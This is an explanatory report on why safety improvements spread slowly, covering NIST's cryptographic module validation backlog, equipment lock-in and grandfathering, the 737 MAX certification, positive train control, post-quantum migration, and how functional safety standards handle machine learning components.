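These arguments are strongest for new features, where the old version still works and the new one might not. They are much weaker once a flaw is public, because attackers then know about it too and the tests on the old version are no longer good evidence that it is safe. NIST's fast route for fixes is therefore reasonable. But improvements such as quantum-resistant encryption still have to join the main queue, even though they protect against a danger that the old version cannot.

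### Attempts to shorten the queue

Complaints about long queues date back to at least November 2013, when Minnoch (2013), who worked at a testing laboratory, put the wait from submission to first comments at five and a half months. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020, just before FIPS 140-3 submissions opened. The sec-certs project's *FIPS 140 MIP entry* pages, compiled from daily copies of NIST's list, show how long individual modules then waited for a review to begin.

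| Module | Joined the queue | Wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, under the old edition | By September 2021 | At least 151 days |
| Rocky Linux GnuTLS | February 2025 | More than 270 days, with no review yet |
| Wind River OpenSSL | December 2025 | 165 days |

NIST first tried to clear the backlog in June 2024 with interim certificates for modules that suppliers had submitted before 2024. Reviewers relied more on the laboratories' reports and checked less themselves, and the certificates lasted two years instead of five. Testing laboratories disagreed about the results. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) called the queue "much improved", but a year later Lawlor thought the measure had not shortened waiting times significantly. By then, 236 modules were in process again. Interim certificates also put off some of the work, because a supplier that wants the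 full five years must make another submission.

NIST began a second attempt to reduce the backlog in October 2025. According to Lawlor, it planned shorter, focused reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level, and aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. NIST missed the second target. The Wind River module's review began only in June 2026, and in July FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and called the backlog "big".

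After that, the number of modules in process fell quickly. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* recorded 226 modules on 3 August and 196 on 22 August, and NIST listed 181 at the end of November. Of the 13 modules then waiting for a reviewer, nine had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all from SK hynix companies, had waited 11 to 16 months. No named module had been in the review stage for more than about four months.

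Certificate numbers also suggest that NIST is working faster. It issued certificate 4985 in March 2025, 5294 in June 2026 and 5581 in mid-November 2026. If NIST numbers certificates in order, it issued about 21 a month between the first two dates and about 53 a month between the last two. Some of these certificates only put a new name on an existing module, which takes little review, so the amount of review work probably rose by less.

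The second attempt therefore seems to have worked, a few months late. But NIST achieved part of the gain by checking some modules less closely, and it is unclear from the lists whether the lighter reviews let more flaws through. A project to automate the process might save time without making the reviews less thorough. NIST (2025) described the existing process as "heavily manual" and said it did not keep pace with technology. The new system would let laboratories send test evidence in a form that computers can check, but it was still a pilot in October 2025, according to Lawlor.

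## Why installed equipment keeps old safeguards in use

A new safeguard protects only the equipment that contains it, and most equipment in use lacks it for years after the standard and the certificate are ready. The United States has required a rear camera in every new car since May 2018, yet insurance researchers expect one in twenty registered vehicles to lack one in 2040. Owners keep old equipment mainly because it still works. They may also need equipment that is compatible with other people's, and the law often exempts old equipment from new rules.

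### Waiting for others to switch

Some safeguards are useful only if other people have them too. An encrypted message, for example, needs a recipient who can decrypt it. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one if firms are unsure what the others want. This does not happen if all firms want the same thing and know everything about each other.

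Suppose ten firms use an old radio system, which is worth 4 a year to each firm plus 1 for every other firm it can talk to. A new system is worth 7 plus 1 for every other firm on it. Each firm now gets 13 and would get 16 if all ten switched, but a firm that switched alone would get only 7. When the firms decide one after another and know each other's preferences, they all switch. The last firm will switch if the other nine have, the ninth can foresee this, and the same reasoning works back to the first. But a firm that doubts whether the others will follow is choosing between a safe 13 and a gamble on 16 or 7. It should go first only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that they will follow. All ten may therefore keep a system that none of them prefers, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

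A year later, Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that a gradual changeover can also cause inertia, because early adopters bear most of the burden of incompatibility. In the example, suppose that a radio lasts ten years and one firm replaces its radio each year. Even if every later firm follows, the first to switch averages only 11.5 a year over the life of its new radio, and the second 12.4. Both would do better if everybody stayed with the old system. Firms from the third onwards gain by switching, but two others have to switch before them.

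The last firm to replace its radio loses during such a changeover because it has fewer and fewer others to talk to. By the ninth year, its old system is worth 4 instead of 13. The firms that switch have no reason to consider this loss, so a new technology can also spread too fast, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum".

A legal deadline removes doubt about whether others will follow. Equipment that works with both systems also helps, because early adopters then lose nothing by switching. But firms with many existing customers may not want to provide it. Farrell and Klemperer conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that such firms often profit from incompatibility and probably seek it too often, and they favour public policy that encourages compatibility.

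### How fast old equipment disappears

A rear camera works equally well whether or not other cars have one, so the delay in its spread is mostly physical. If only new units must comply, every unit lasts *L* years and owners replace them at an even pace, the share of the stock that complies after *t* years is

share = *t*/*L*

With *L* at 25 years, a fifth of the stock complies after five years and half after twelve and a half.

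Cars provide a good test of the formula. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines American registration records with data on each model's safety features. The table shows how long each increase in a feature's availability takes according to the report's estimates and forecasts, and how long the formula gives for the same increase. The starting figure for automatic braking comes from *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, published by the institute's sister organisation, IIHS.

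| Feature | Share of registered vehicles | Time taken or forecast | Time by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic front braking | 5% in 2018 to 28% in 2023 | 5 years | 5.8 years |
| Automatic front braking | 28% in 2023 to 51% in 2028 | 5 years | 5.8 years |
| Rear cameras | 57% in 2023 to 76% in 2028 | 5 years | 4.8 years |
| Rear cameras | 76% in 2028 to 95% in 2040 | 12 years | 4.8 years |
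| Stability control | 80% in 2023 to 95% in 2034 | 11 years | 3.8 years |

(The stability control figures count vehicles on which it was standard or optional.)

The formula is about right in the middle of a changeover and far too optimistic at the end. It assumes that every car lasts 25 years, but some crash in their first year and others run for 40. A better rule for the later stage is that a steady fraction of the remaining old vehicles disappears each year. On the institute's figures, the share of vehicles without cameras shrinks by about 11 per cent a year to 2028 and 12 per cent a year after that. The share without stability control also shrinks by about 12 per cent a year. At those rates, the number of unprotected vehicles halves every five or six years. Some of this regularity may come from the institute's statistical model, since most of the figures are forecasts.

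The Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) calculated that requiring a feature on new cars, starting with 2016 models, would help it reach 95 per cent of vehicles at most six years sooner. The gain is limited because carmakers already fit popular features without a mandate, and a rule for new cars doesn't change the old ones.

### Exemptions that make old equipment last longer

The formula treats *L* as fixed, but a rule can change *L*. Grandfathering lets existing products or designs keep meeting earlier rules. Stavins (2005) argues in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that owners keep old equipment longer when only new equipment must meet a stricter standard.

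The reason is cost. An owner normally replaces a machine when running it for another year costs more than a year of owning and running a new one. Suppose that the new machine costs *c* more a year because of the rule, and that the old one becomes *m* more expensive to run with each year of age. The owner then delays the replacement by

extra years = *c*/*m*

If the rule adds $20,000 a year to the cost of the new machine and the old one's costs rise by $5,000 a year, the owner keeps the old machine for four more years. Suppose the old machine causes 10 units of harm a year, an ordinary new one 6, and one that meets the rule 2. Without the rule, the owner would buy the ordinary new machine today. With the rule, the old machine runs for four more years, and its replacement must then run for another four before total harm falls to what it would have been without the rule.

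Coal-fired power stations are the standard example. In 1970, Congress exempted existing plants from the Clean Air Act's standards for new ones, partly because the old plants seemed likely to close soon. But exhaust-cleaning equipment could add $100 million or more to the cost of a new plant, so the old ones became more valuable. Some that seemed close to retirement in 1970 were still running 45 years later, and their owners had a strong reason to lobby to keep the exemption.

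Stavins found that empirical studies confirm the rules delay replacement and raise the total cost of cutting pollution. Only some of the studies also found that the rules slowed environmental progress. His evidence concerns pollution, but the mechanism depends only on costs, so it should apply to safety equipment too.

Legislators still have reasons to exempt old equipment. Stavins (2005) notes in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that building a control into a new plant is often cheaper in the short term than adding it to an old one. An owner who followed the law when buying a machine can also reasonably object to paying again. These are good arguments for giving owners time, but weaker ones for an exemption with no end date, which makes it worthwhile to keep an old plant running.

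### The Boeing 737 MAX and its 1967 certificate

In aviation, an exemption can cover brand-new machines, provided that the maker builds them to an old design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each airliner design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that modifies the design can ask the FAA to amend this certificate instead of issuing a new one. Under a regulation known as the changed product rule (14 CFR 21.101), the modified aircraft must in principle meet the requirements in force on the date of the application. But the maker may use older requirements in any of these cases:

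- The change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newer requirement would not contribute materially to safety.
- Meeting the newer requirement would be impractical.

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in December 1967. It approved the 737 MAX, which has larger engines mounted further forward, as an amendment to that certificate in March 2017. Many parts of the MAX had to meet recent requirements, but its system for alerting the crew to faults did not have to meet all of them.

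The FAA revised its rule on crew alerts in 2010. The new version required alerts that help pilots identify a fault and decide what to do, are ranked by urgency, and can be silenced when false. Boeing's other modern airliners had a central display that listed faults in order of urgency, but the 737 still relied on an older arrangement of separate lights and warnings. Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical for the 737 MAX, and the FAA accepted this.

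Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor gave too high a reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. In response, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the pilots' control column, as well as warnings about speed and altitude.

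The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS without simulating the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The NTSB recommended better tools to help crews work out which fault to deal with first. A month later, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended changing the rules for modified aircraft so that regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft. In its final report in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed commercial pressure, Boeing's faulty assumptions about MCAS, Boeing's concealment of information and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee also reported that a warning meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft because Boeing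 had linked it to an optional display.

The older alerting system left the crews to sort out several simultaneous warnings themselves, the problem that the 2010 rule addressed. The findings do not show that a modern system would have prevented the crashes. MCAS was new, and its reliance on a single sensor was a poor design under any edition of the rules.

Boeing and the airlines had a serious safety argument for keeping the old cockpit. An airline can assign its 737 pilots to any of its 737s, and pilots who alternate between two different cockpits may use the wrong procedure in an emergency. A common cockpit also saved money on training. Experienced 737 pilots needed only a short computer course to fly the MAX, and the House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. But the safety argument holds only if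 pilots know how the models differ, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Each 737 sold with the old cockpit also made the next change harder, as in Farrell and Saloner's model, because the first airline to take a new cockpit would have to run it alongside its existing fleet. After the crashes, Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that date, and in 2022 Boeing warned that pilots could become confused if only some versions had the new system. The Allied Pilots Association, the union at American Airlines, rejected that claim and opposed an extension. Congress lifted the deadline but required a further check on the angle readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and speed warnings. Aircraft already in service must have both within three years of the certification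 of the largest version, the MAX 10. This seems a sensible compromise, because it deals with the particular danger on old and new aircraft while keeping the cockpits similar.

### Fifty years to stop trains automatically

Positive train control stops or slows a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the limits ahead, which it receives by radio or from devices on the track, and applies the brakes if necessary. In 1970, after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, and killed four people, the NTSB recommended that the government study automatic train control.

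Congress did not require positive train control until October 2008. The month before, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law set a deadline of December 2015, which Congress later moved to 2018, with extensions to 2020 for railways that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track that needed it. Since 1969, the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that it thought the system could have prevented. More than 300 people died in those accidents.

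The recommendation took 38 years to become law, and the railways then took 12 years to comply, finishing five years after the original deadline. Three obstacles contributed to these delays at different times.

Cost explains most of the delay in the first 38 years. The Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of between $440 million and $674 million, or about $20 of cost for each dollar of benefit. Supporters also expected savings from running trains more efficiently, but the railways disputed this. Given official estimates like these, neither the railways nor their regulator had much reason to act until Congress made them in 2008. After that, the publicly funded commuter lines were still slowed by having to find the money, but cost was no longer a reason to refuse.

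Radio spectrum became a problem only once the law required the system. Congress had not set aside any frequencies for it. The large freight railways had jointly bought some, but commuter lines in crowded cities had to find a private owner willing to sell or lease. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died. Amtrak had installed train control there but had not yet switched it on, partly because it had trouble obtaining frequencies. The railways also needed thousands of antenna poles. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission halted their construction because nobody had reviewed the effect on historic and tribal sites. It approved a faster review procedure about a year later.

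Compatibility mattered in both periods because American railways run trains over each other's tracks, and a locomotive must work with the equipment of every railway it visits. Before 2008, a railway that installed the system alone would have gained full protection only for its own trains on its own track. After 2008, the railways had to agree on common equipment and then test each visiting railway's trains on each host's track. The large freight railways chose a system based on satellite positioning and radio, while Amtrak's main line in the Northeast already used one based on transponders between the rails, so some locomotives needed both.

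These problems overlapped with each other and with unfinished software, so it is impossible to say how many months of delay each one caused. Compatibility was probably the larger cause of delay after 2008, because the halt to antenna construction ended in 2014, while railways were still testing in 2020 whether their equipment worked together.

### Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

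No quantum computer can yet break the encryption in common use, so governments are trying to replace it ahead of the danger. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for moving to the quantum-resistant methods it approved in 2024. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Users may continue with a deprecated method at their own risk. The deprecation covers the two main families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), so nobody can put off the change by using longer keys.

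An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists these deadlines and the dates that other governments and some companies have chosen.

| Date | Who must or plans to change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2030 | Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Milestones for critical government systems |
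| 2029 | Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Everything |
| End of 2030 | The most sensitive US federal systems | Methods for agreeing on keys |
| End of 2031 | The most sensitive US federal systems | Digital signatures |
| End of 2035 | Everyone who must follow NIST's standards | All remaining vulnerable methods |

Key agreement comes first because an attacker can record messages today and could decrypt them later with a quantum computer, whereas forging a signature requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery.

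Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, reduced the timing problem to an inequality. Data are at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long the replacement takes and *z* is the time until a quantum computer can break the old method. If an agency finishes at the end of 2035 and its last vulnerable messages must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if no such computer exists before the end of 2045. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) cites predictions that one may arrive within 10 to 20 years, which from October 2026 means between 2036 and 2046. Almost all of that range is too early for this agency.

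The replacement may also take longer than the timetable allows. EconoTimes reports NIST's estimate that adopting the new methods across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. If that period began when the standards were published in August 2024, adoption would finish between 2034 and 2044, so only the fastest part of that range would meet the 2035 date. NIST wrote that the earlier federal deadlines "leave little margin".

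American agencies have been slow to begin replacing vulnerable encryption. GAO examined 24 of them against three preparatory practices from the White House budget office's guidance, and none had fully addressed all three. GAO found that this was because agencies lacked staff who understood cryptography, procedures for listing where they used vulnerable methods and estimating the cost of replacing them, and plans for testing the new ones. The list matters most because an agency cannot replace encryption it does not know it has, and much of its encryption is inside products bought from others.

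GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, and 12 of the agencies agreed. It finished the confidential version of its report in September 2025 and then spent a year preparing a public one, so the findings are older than they look. Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the budget office has since told agencies to replace their systems in phases and submit a plan, so they may have made progress that GAO's report does not cover. Agencies also depend on suppliers, who must wait in the queue for certified encryption modules.

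Reluctance to go first is a smaller problem on the web than it was on the railways. A browser and a server choose an encryption method at the start of each connection, so a server can offer the new method and still serve browsers that support only the old one. NIST also allows hybrid methods, which combine the old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrid methods need more computing power and add complexity.

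Hardware is harder to change, partly because some devices check their own software with a method fixed in the chip at the factory, which no update can replace. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. A device bought in 2026 with a working life of 15 years would stay in use until 2041, six years after NIST's final date, so its owner would have to scrap it early or ask for an exemption. Rules about purchases therefore need to come well before rules about use. The NSA will generally require new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from 1 January 2027.

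The NSA issued its warning after AI developers privately disclosed discoveries that affect cryptography now in use (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expect attacks to improve. The agency also urged operators to build systems in which they can change the encryption method without replacing the equipment (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Such systems cost more at first, but owners could respond to the next discovery with a software update, even if it exposed a weakness in one of the new methods.

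## Industrial safety standards and machine learning

Standards for safety-critical software assume that engineers decide what a program will do before they write it. Machine learning programs instead derive their rules from examples, and nobody writes those rules down. The main industrial standard has advised against such software for most safety functions since 2010, and its replacement was still unpublished in early December 2026. Manufacturers can still use machine learning if they surround it with older technology that inspectors already know how to check.

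### What the standards assume

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as by closing a valve before a tank bursts. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it. Carmakers use ISO 26262, and makers of aircraft software use DO-178C. All three grade each function by the harm its failure could cause, and require more rigorous work at higher grades. IEC 61508 has four grades, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The strictest grade in DO-178C is level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

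Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* follows a typical requirement through the development process: the software must shut down a reactor when the pressure is too high. The architecture document assigns the pressure reading to one module, the decision to a particular controller and the valve command to another module. The detailed design then names the pressure transmitter, the valve, and the card and channel each is wired to. Once programmers have written the code, testers work back up through the same documents, checking each module against its design, the assembled software against the architecture, and the whole system against the original requirement. An assessor can pick any piece of code and ask which requirement it serves.

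The standards demand all this paperwork because testing alone can rarely show that a system is safe enough. A SIL 2 function in frequent use may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours. If failures happen at a constant rate *λ* and testers see none, the testing needed for 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *λ* is

hours = 3/*λ*

For SIL 2, that is at least three million hours, or about 340 years on one machine. A manufacturer could spread the hours over 1,000 machines and finish in about four months, but would have to start again after any significant change to the software.

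### Why a trained neural network does not fit

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that use numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes where such a network departs from the aviation standards. The same difficulties arise in factories and cars, for example with a network that finds people in camera images.

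Engineers can write a safety requirement such as "detect any person in the aisle", but they cannot define a person in terms of pixels. They collect labelled pictures instead, and these become the real specification. If none of the pictures shows a person in a wheelchair, the specification has a gap that no reviewer can find by reading the requirement.

The assessor also cannot trace the requirement to the code. The code that runs the network is short and contains nothing about people. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, perhaps millions of them, and no engineer can identify the ones that recognise a crouching worker.

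Measuring test coverage does not help either. For the more critical aircraft software, testers must show that their tests have run every part of the code. If no test has reached some branch of an ordinary program, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement. In a neural network, every input passes through essentially the same calculations, so a single picture can give 100 per cent coverage without revealing missing tests or unneeded code.

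Individual test results also prove less about a neural network than about a conventional program. If a conventional program shuts down a reactor at 10.1 bar and not at 9.9, a reviewer can read the code and see that it will also do so at 12. A network that recognises a person in two similar pictures may still miss the same person in a third. Developers also train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on small ones in aircraft, which can subtly change the results.

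*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) identifies the underlying problem: a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it will learn. A developer can therefore apply every technique in IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or DO-178C and still not know how the product will behave.

Industrial safety standards also set reliability targets far beyond those of ordinary machine learning. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy that AI models typically aim for with SIL 4, which at its strictest allows one failure in about 100,000 years. On the Copenhagen Metro, the system that stops trains from taking conflicting routes is SIL 4, and even the doors are SIL 3.

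Accuracy can be roughly converted into failures per hour. A camera system that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so at 99 per cent accuracy it makes 360 mistakes an hour. SIL 2 allows this system at most one dangerous failure in 36 billion decisions. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because one wrong answer is seldom dangerous and the system can combine several images. But combining images has limited benefit, because a network that misses a person in one image will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later.

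### The 2010 edition and its revision

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports the advice on AI in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. The table lists this advice alongside the standard's failure limits for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed | Advice on AI |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours | None either way |
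| SIL 2 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours | Not recommended |

Lundteigen writes that this edition "does not permit" AI, which is a little too strong. By Lundteigen's own account, "not recommended" means that the standard strongly advises against a technique and that a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. The difference may be small in practice, because an assessor has little reason to accept a justification that the standard provides no method for judging. Analog Devices quotes a more encouraging clause from the 2010 edition, under which AI may support "supervisory actions" in separate channels of a system.

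The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. IEC put a draft of its software part to national committees from February to May 2025. The final vote on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected publication date of early 2027, about 17 years after the second edition.

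The new edition replaces the blanket advice with three classes of software. Developers can build and check class I software, which may include simple forms of AI, using the existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, and suitable ones are known. Nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. Under the 2025 draft that BSI opened for comment, the general part applies to class I, and to class II if the developer also meets a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The BSI draft of the software part also mentions class III but does not make clear what requirements such software would have to meet.

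TS 22440 was still in preparation in 2026. If the final text keeps this arrangement, manufacturers with class II software will be able to buy the new IEC 61508 before they can buy the document needed to apply it.

### A conventional monitor around a learned component

A manufacturer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the neural network out of the safety function. The network runs the machine, and a separate monitor, built with conventional hardware and software, checks a few measurements. If one goes outside its limits, the monitor takes control from the network and switches to a simple fallback, usually slowing or stopping the machine. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, includes this arrangement among the uses of AI it describes. The arrangement was also possible under the older standards, because an assessor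 can treat the network as part of the hazardous machinery, like a motor that might speed out of control.

A robot arm might use a neural network to decide how to pick parts out of a bin. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller compares it with two limits. The controller slows the arm at the outer limit and stops it at the inner one. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, limits reduced speed to 250 millimetres per second. Both the speed limit and the protective stop must by default meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or an equivalent level.

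The inner limit has to leave enough room for the arm to stop before it reaches a person who is still walking towards it. In simplified form:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + arm's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

Suppose the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm can brake from 2 metres per second to a standstill in half a second. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the arm needs a separation of 1.86 metres to stop safely from full speed. From the reduced speed it needs only about 0.5 metres, so the person can work much closer to a slow arm. The outer limit must be about 2.1 metres, because the gap can shrink by 1.55 metres while the arm slows down, and about 0.5 metres must remain.

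Certifiers can check this system by the usual method. The requirement is a pair of distances, an engineer can trace it to a few lines of code, and testers can place an object just inside and just outside each limit. Certifiers don't need to know how the network chooses the arm's movements, because the monitor limits the arm's speed near people regardless of the network's output.

The manufacturer also benefits, because it can retrain the network every month without changing the certified monitor, as long as the arm's top speed, load and braking stay within the figures in the safety calculation. Suppliers of encryption software keep their certified modules small for the same reason.

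If the monitor's failures are unrelated to the network's mistakes, the rate of harm is

harm rate = dangerous commands per year × share that the monitor misses

A network that sends the arm towards somebody once a year, with a monitor that fails one time in 500, would cause an accident about once in 500 years. But suppose both relied on cameras, and the glare that made the network overlook a person also blinded the monitor half the time. The accident rate would then be once in two years. This is a good reason to give the monitor a different kind of sensor.

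### Where the monitor fails

A monitor can only react to what it measures. The laser scanner measures distance, but it cannot detect what the arm is holding or predict what will happen when the arm lets go. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Nobody is too close and nothing is moving too fast, so a monitor of speed and distance would not stop the robot.

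Sometimes a neural network's whole task is to recognise a hazard. A driverless freight train has to spot obstacles on the track ahead, and developers use neural networks for this because conventional programs are poor at interpreting images. A monitor that could reliably check the network's answer would also need to recognise obstacles.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, concluded from the available performance data that a single learned detector could not reach SIL 3. They proposed two independent detectors and a simple voting device that chooses the safer answer. If either detector reports an obstacle, the train treats it as real, and if they disagree about the distance, the train uses the shorter one. Both detectors could even be neural networks, if they were trained differently.

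A second obstacle detector helps more when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one obstacle in a million. If the second also misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first misses, for example because neither was trained on fallen trees, both miss one in 10,000. Adding the second detector also nearly doubles the number of false alarms, since either detector can stop the train.

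The monitor also needs something safe to switch to. Stopping works for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A two-legged robot falls over if the monitor cuts its power. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Their fallback has to keep them balanced while they sit or kneel, so certifiers must approve a much more complicated program than one that applies a brake. Work on the standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and it was still at the committee draft stage in 2026.

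### What the newer documents allow

TR 5469 describes ways to use AI inside a safety function and in equipment that a conventional safety function guards. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so a developer cannot certify a product against it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry from the German standards body DIN, says that the first part of TS 22440 will cover AI within safety functions and AI tools for designing them. Developers would use it alongside the ordinary functional safety standards.

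The engineer at Analog Devices could find no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the standard for cars, although new cars already seemed to use AI widely. The engineer reasoned that, in theory, the advice in IEC 61508 discouraging AI therefore applied. ISO's publicly available specification 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), instead gives carmakers a method for arguing that a learned component is safe enough, using evidence about the training data, the surrounding architecture and the tests. *ISO PAS 8800 the safety of AI in road vehicles*, a company's guide, explains that the specification adds to the existing car standards and does not replace them. The specification's six-year limit runs out at the end of 2030.

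Aviation regulators have so far approved learned software case by case. Collins Aerospace, an American supplier, replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The function only advises the pilot, so it was classified as level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and they agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not accept the network's small role in a larger system as a reason to relax its requirements.

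The joint standard from SAE International, an engineers' association, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, would spare other applicants that negotiation. It is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, and it adds steps for choosing data, training the model and checking that the version in the aircraft behaves like the trained one. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies only up to level C, and only to models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once in service. The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B.

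The draft standard's two most important users also have doubts about it. The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers train a model and too little on how the finished model performs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was mainly worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. EASA went ahead and proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, as EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities.

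The 2025 robot standard makes the conventional safeguards more flexible. The 2011 edition required the same high level for all safety-related controls, while the new one sets a default for each function and lets designers depart from it after a fuller risk assessment. Requirements are lighter for very weak robots. The new edition also includes force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people without a fence, which ISO had previously published separately. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. IBF Solutions' summary of the main changes includes no method for certifying a learned component, so the arm in the bin-picking example would still need its laser scanner.

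| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TR 5469 (general) | Published in January 2024 |
| TS 22440 (general) | In draft; comments on the third part closed in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Published in December 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aircraft) | In draft; publication due on 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 10218 (robots) | Published in February 2025; cited in the EU's Official Journal in September 2026 |

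The aviation committee has been working on its standard since 2019. A first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives the date as 31 December, and the committee next meets on 7 December. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. Robot developers have already moved to models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. Even on the revised schedule, the first edition will therefore cover an older and simpler kind of machine learning than the one developers most want to use.

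### An obstacle or a sensible precaution?

Testing a feature's behaviour can be enough to verify some uses of machine learning, but not the most critical ones. Some engineers think the technology inside a product should not matter. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford of Collins Aerospace says that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and that pilots don't care whether it contains a neural network. This approach suits the cruising-altitude function, because testers could compare the network with the calculation it replaced and a pilot can ignore bad advice. But a failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours, and by the formula for failure-free testing, showing this from behaviour alone would take three billion hours.

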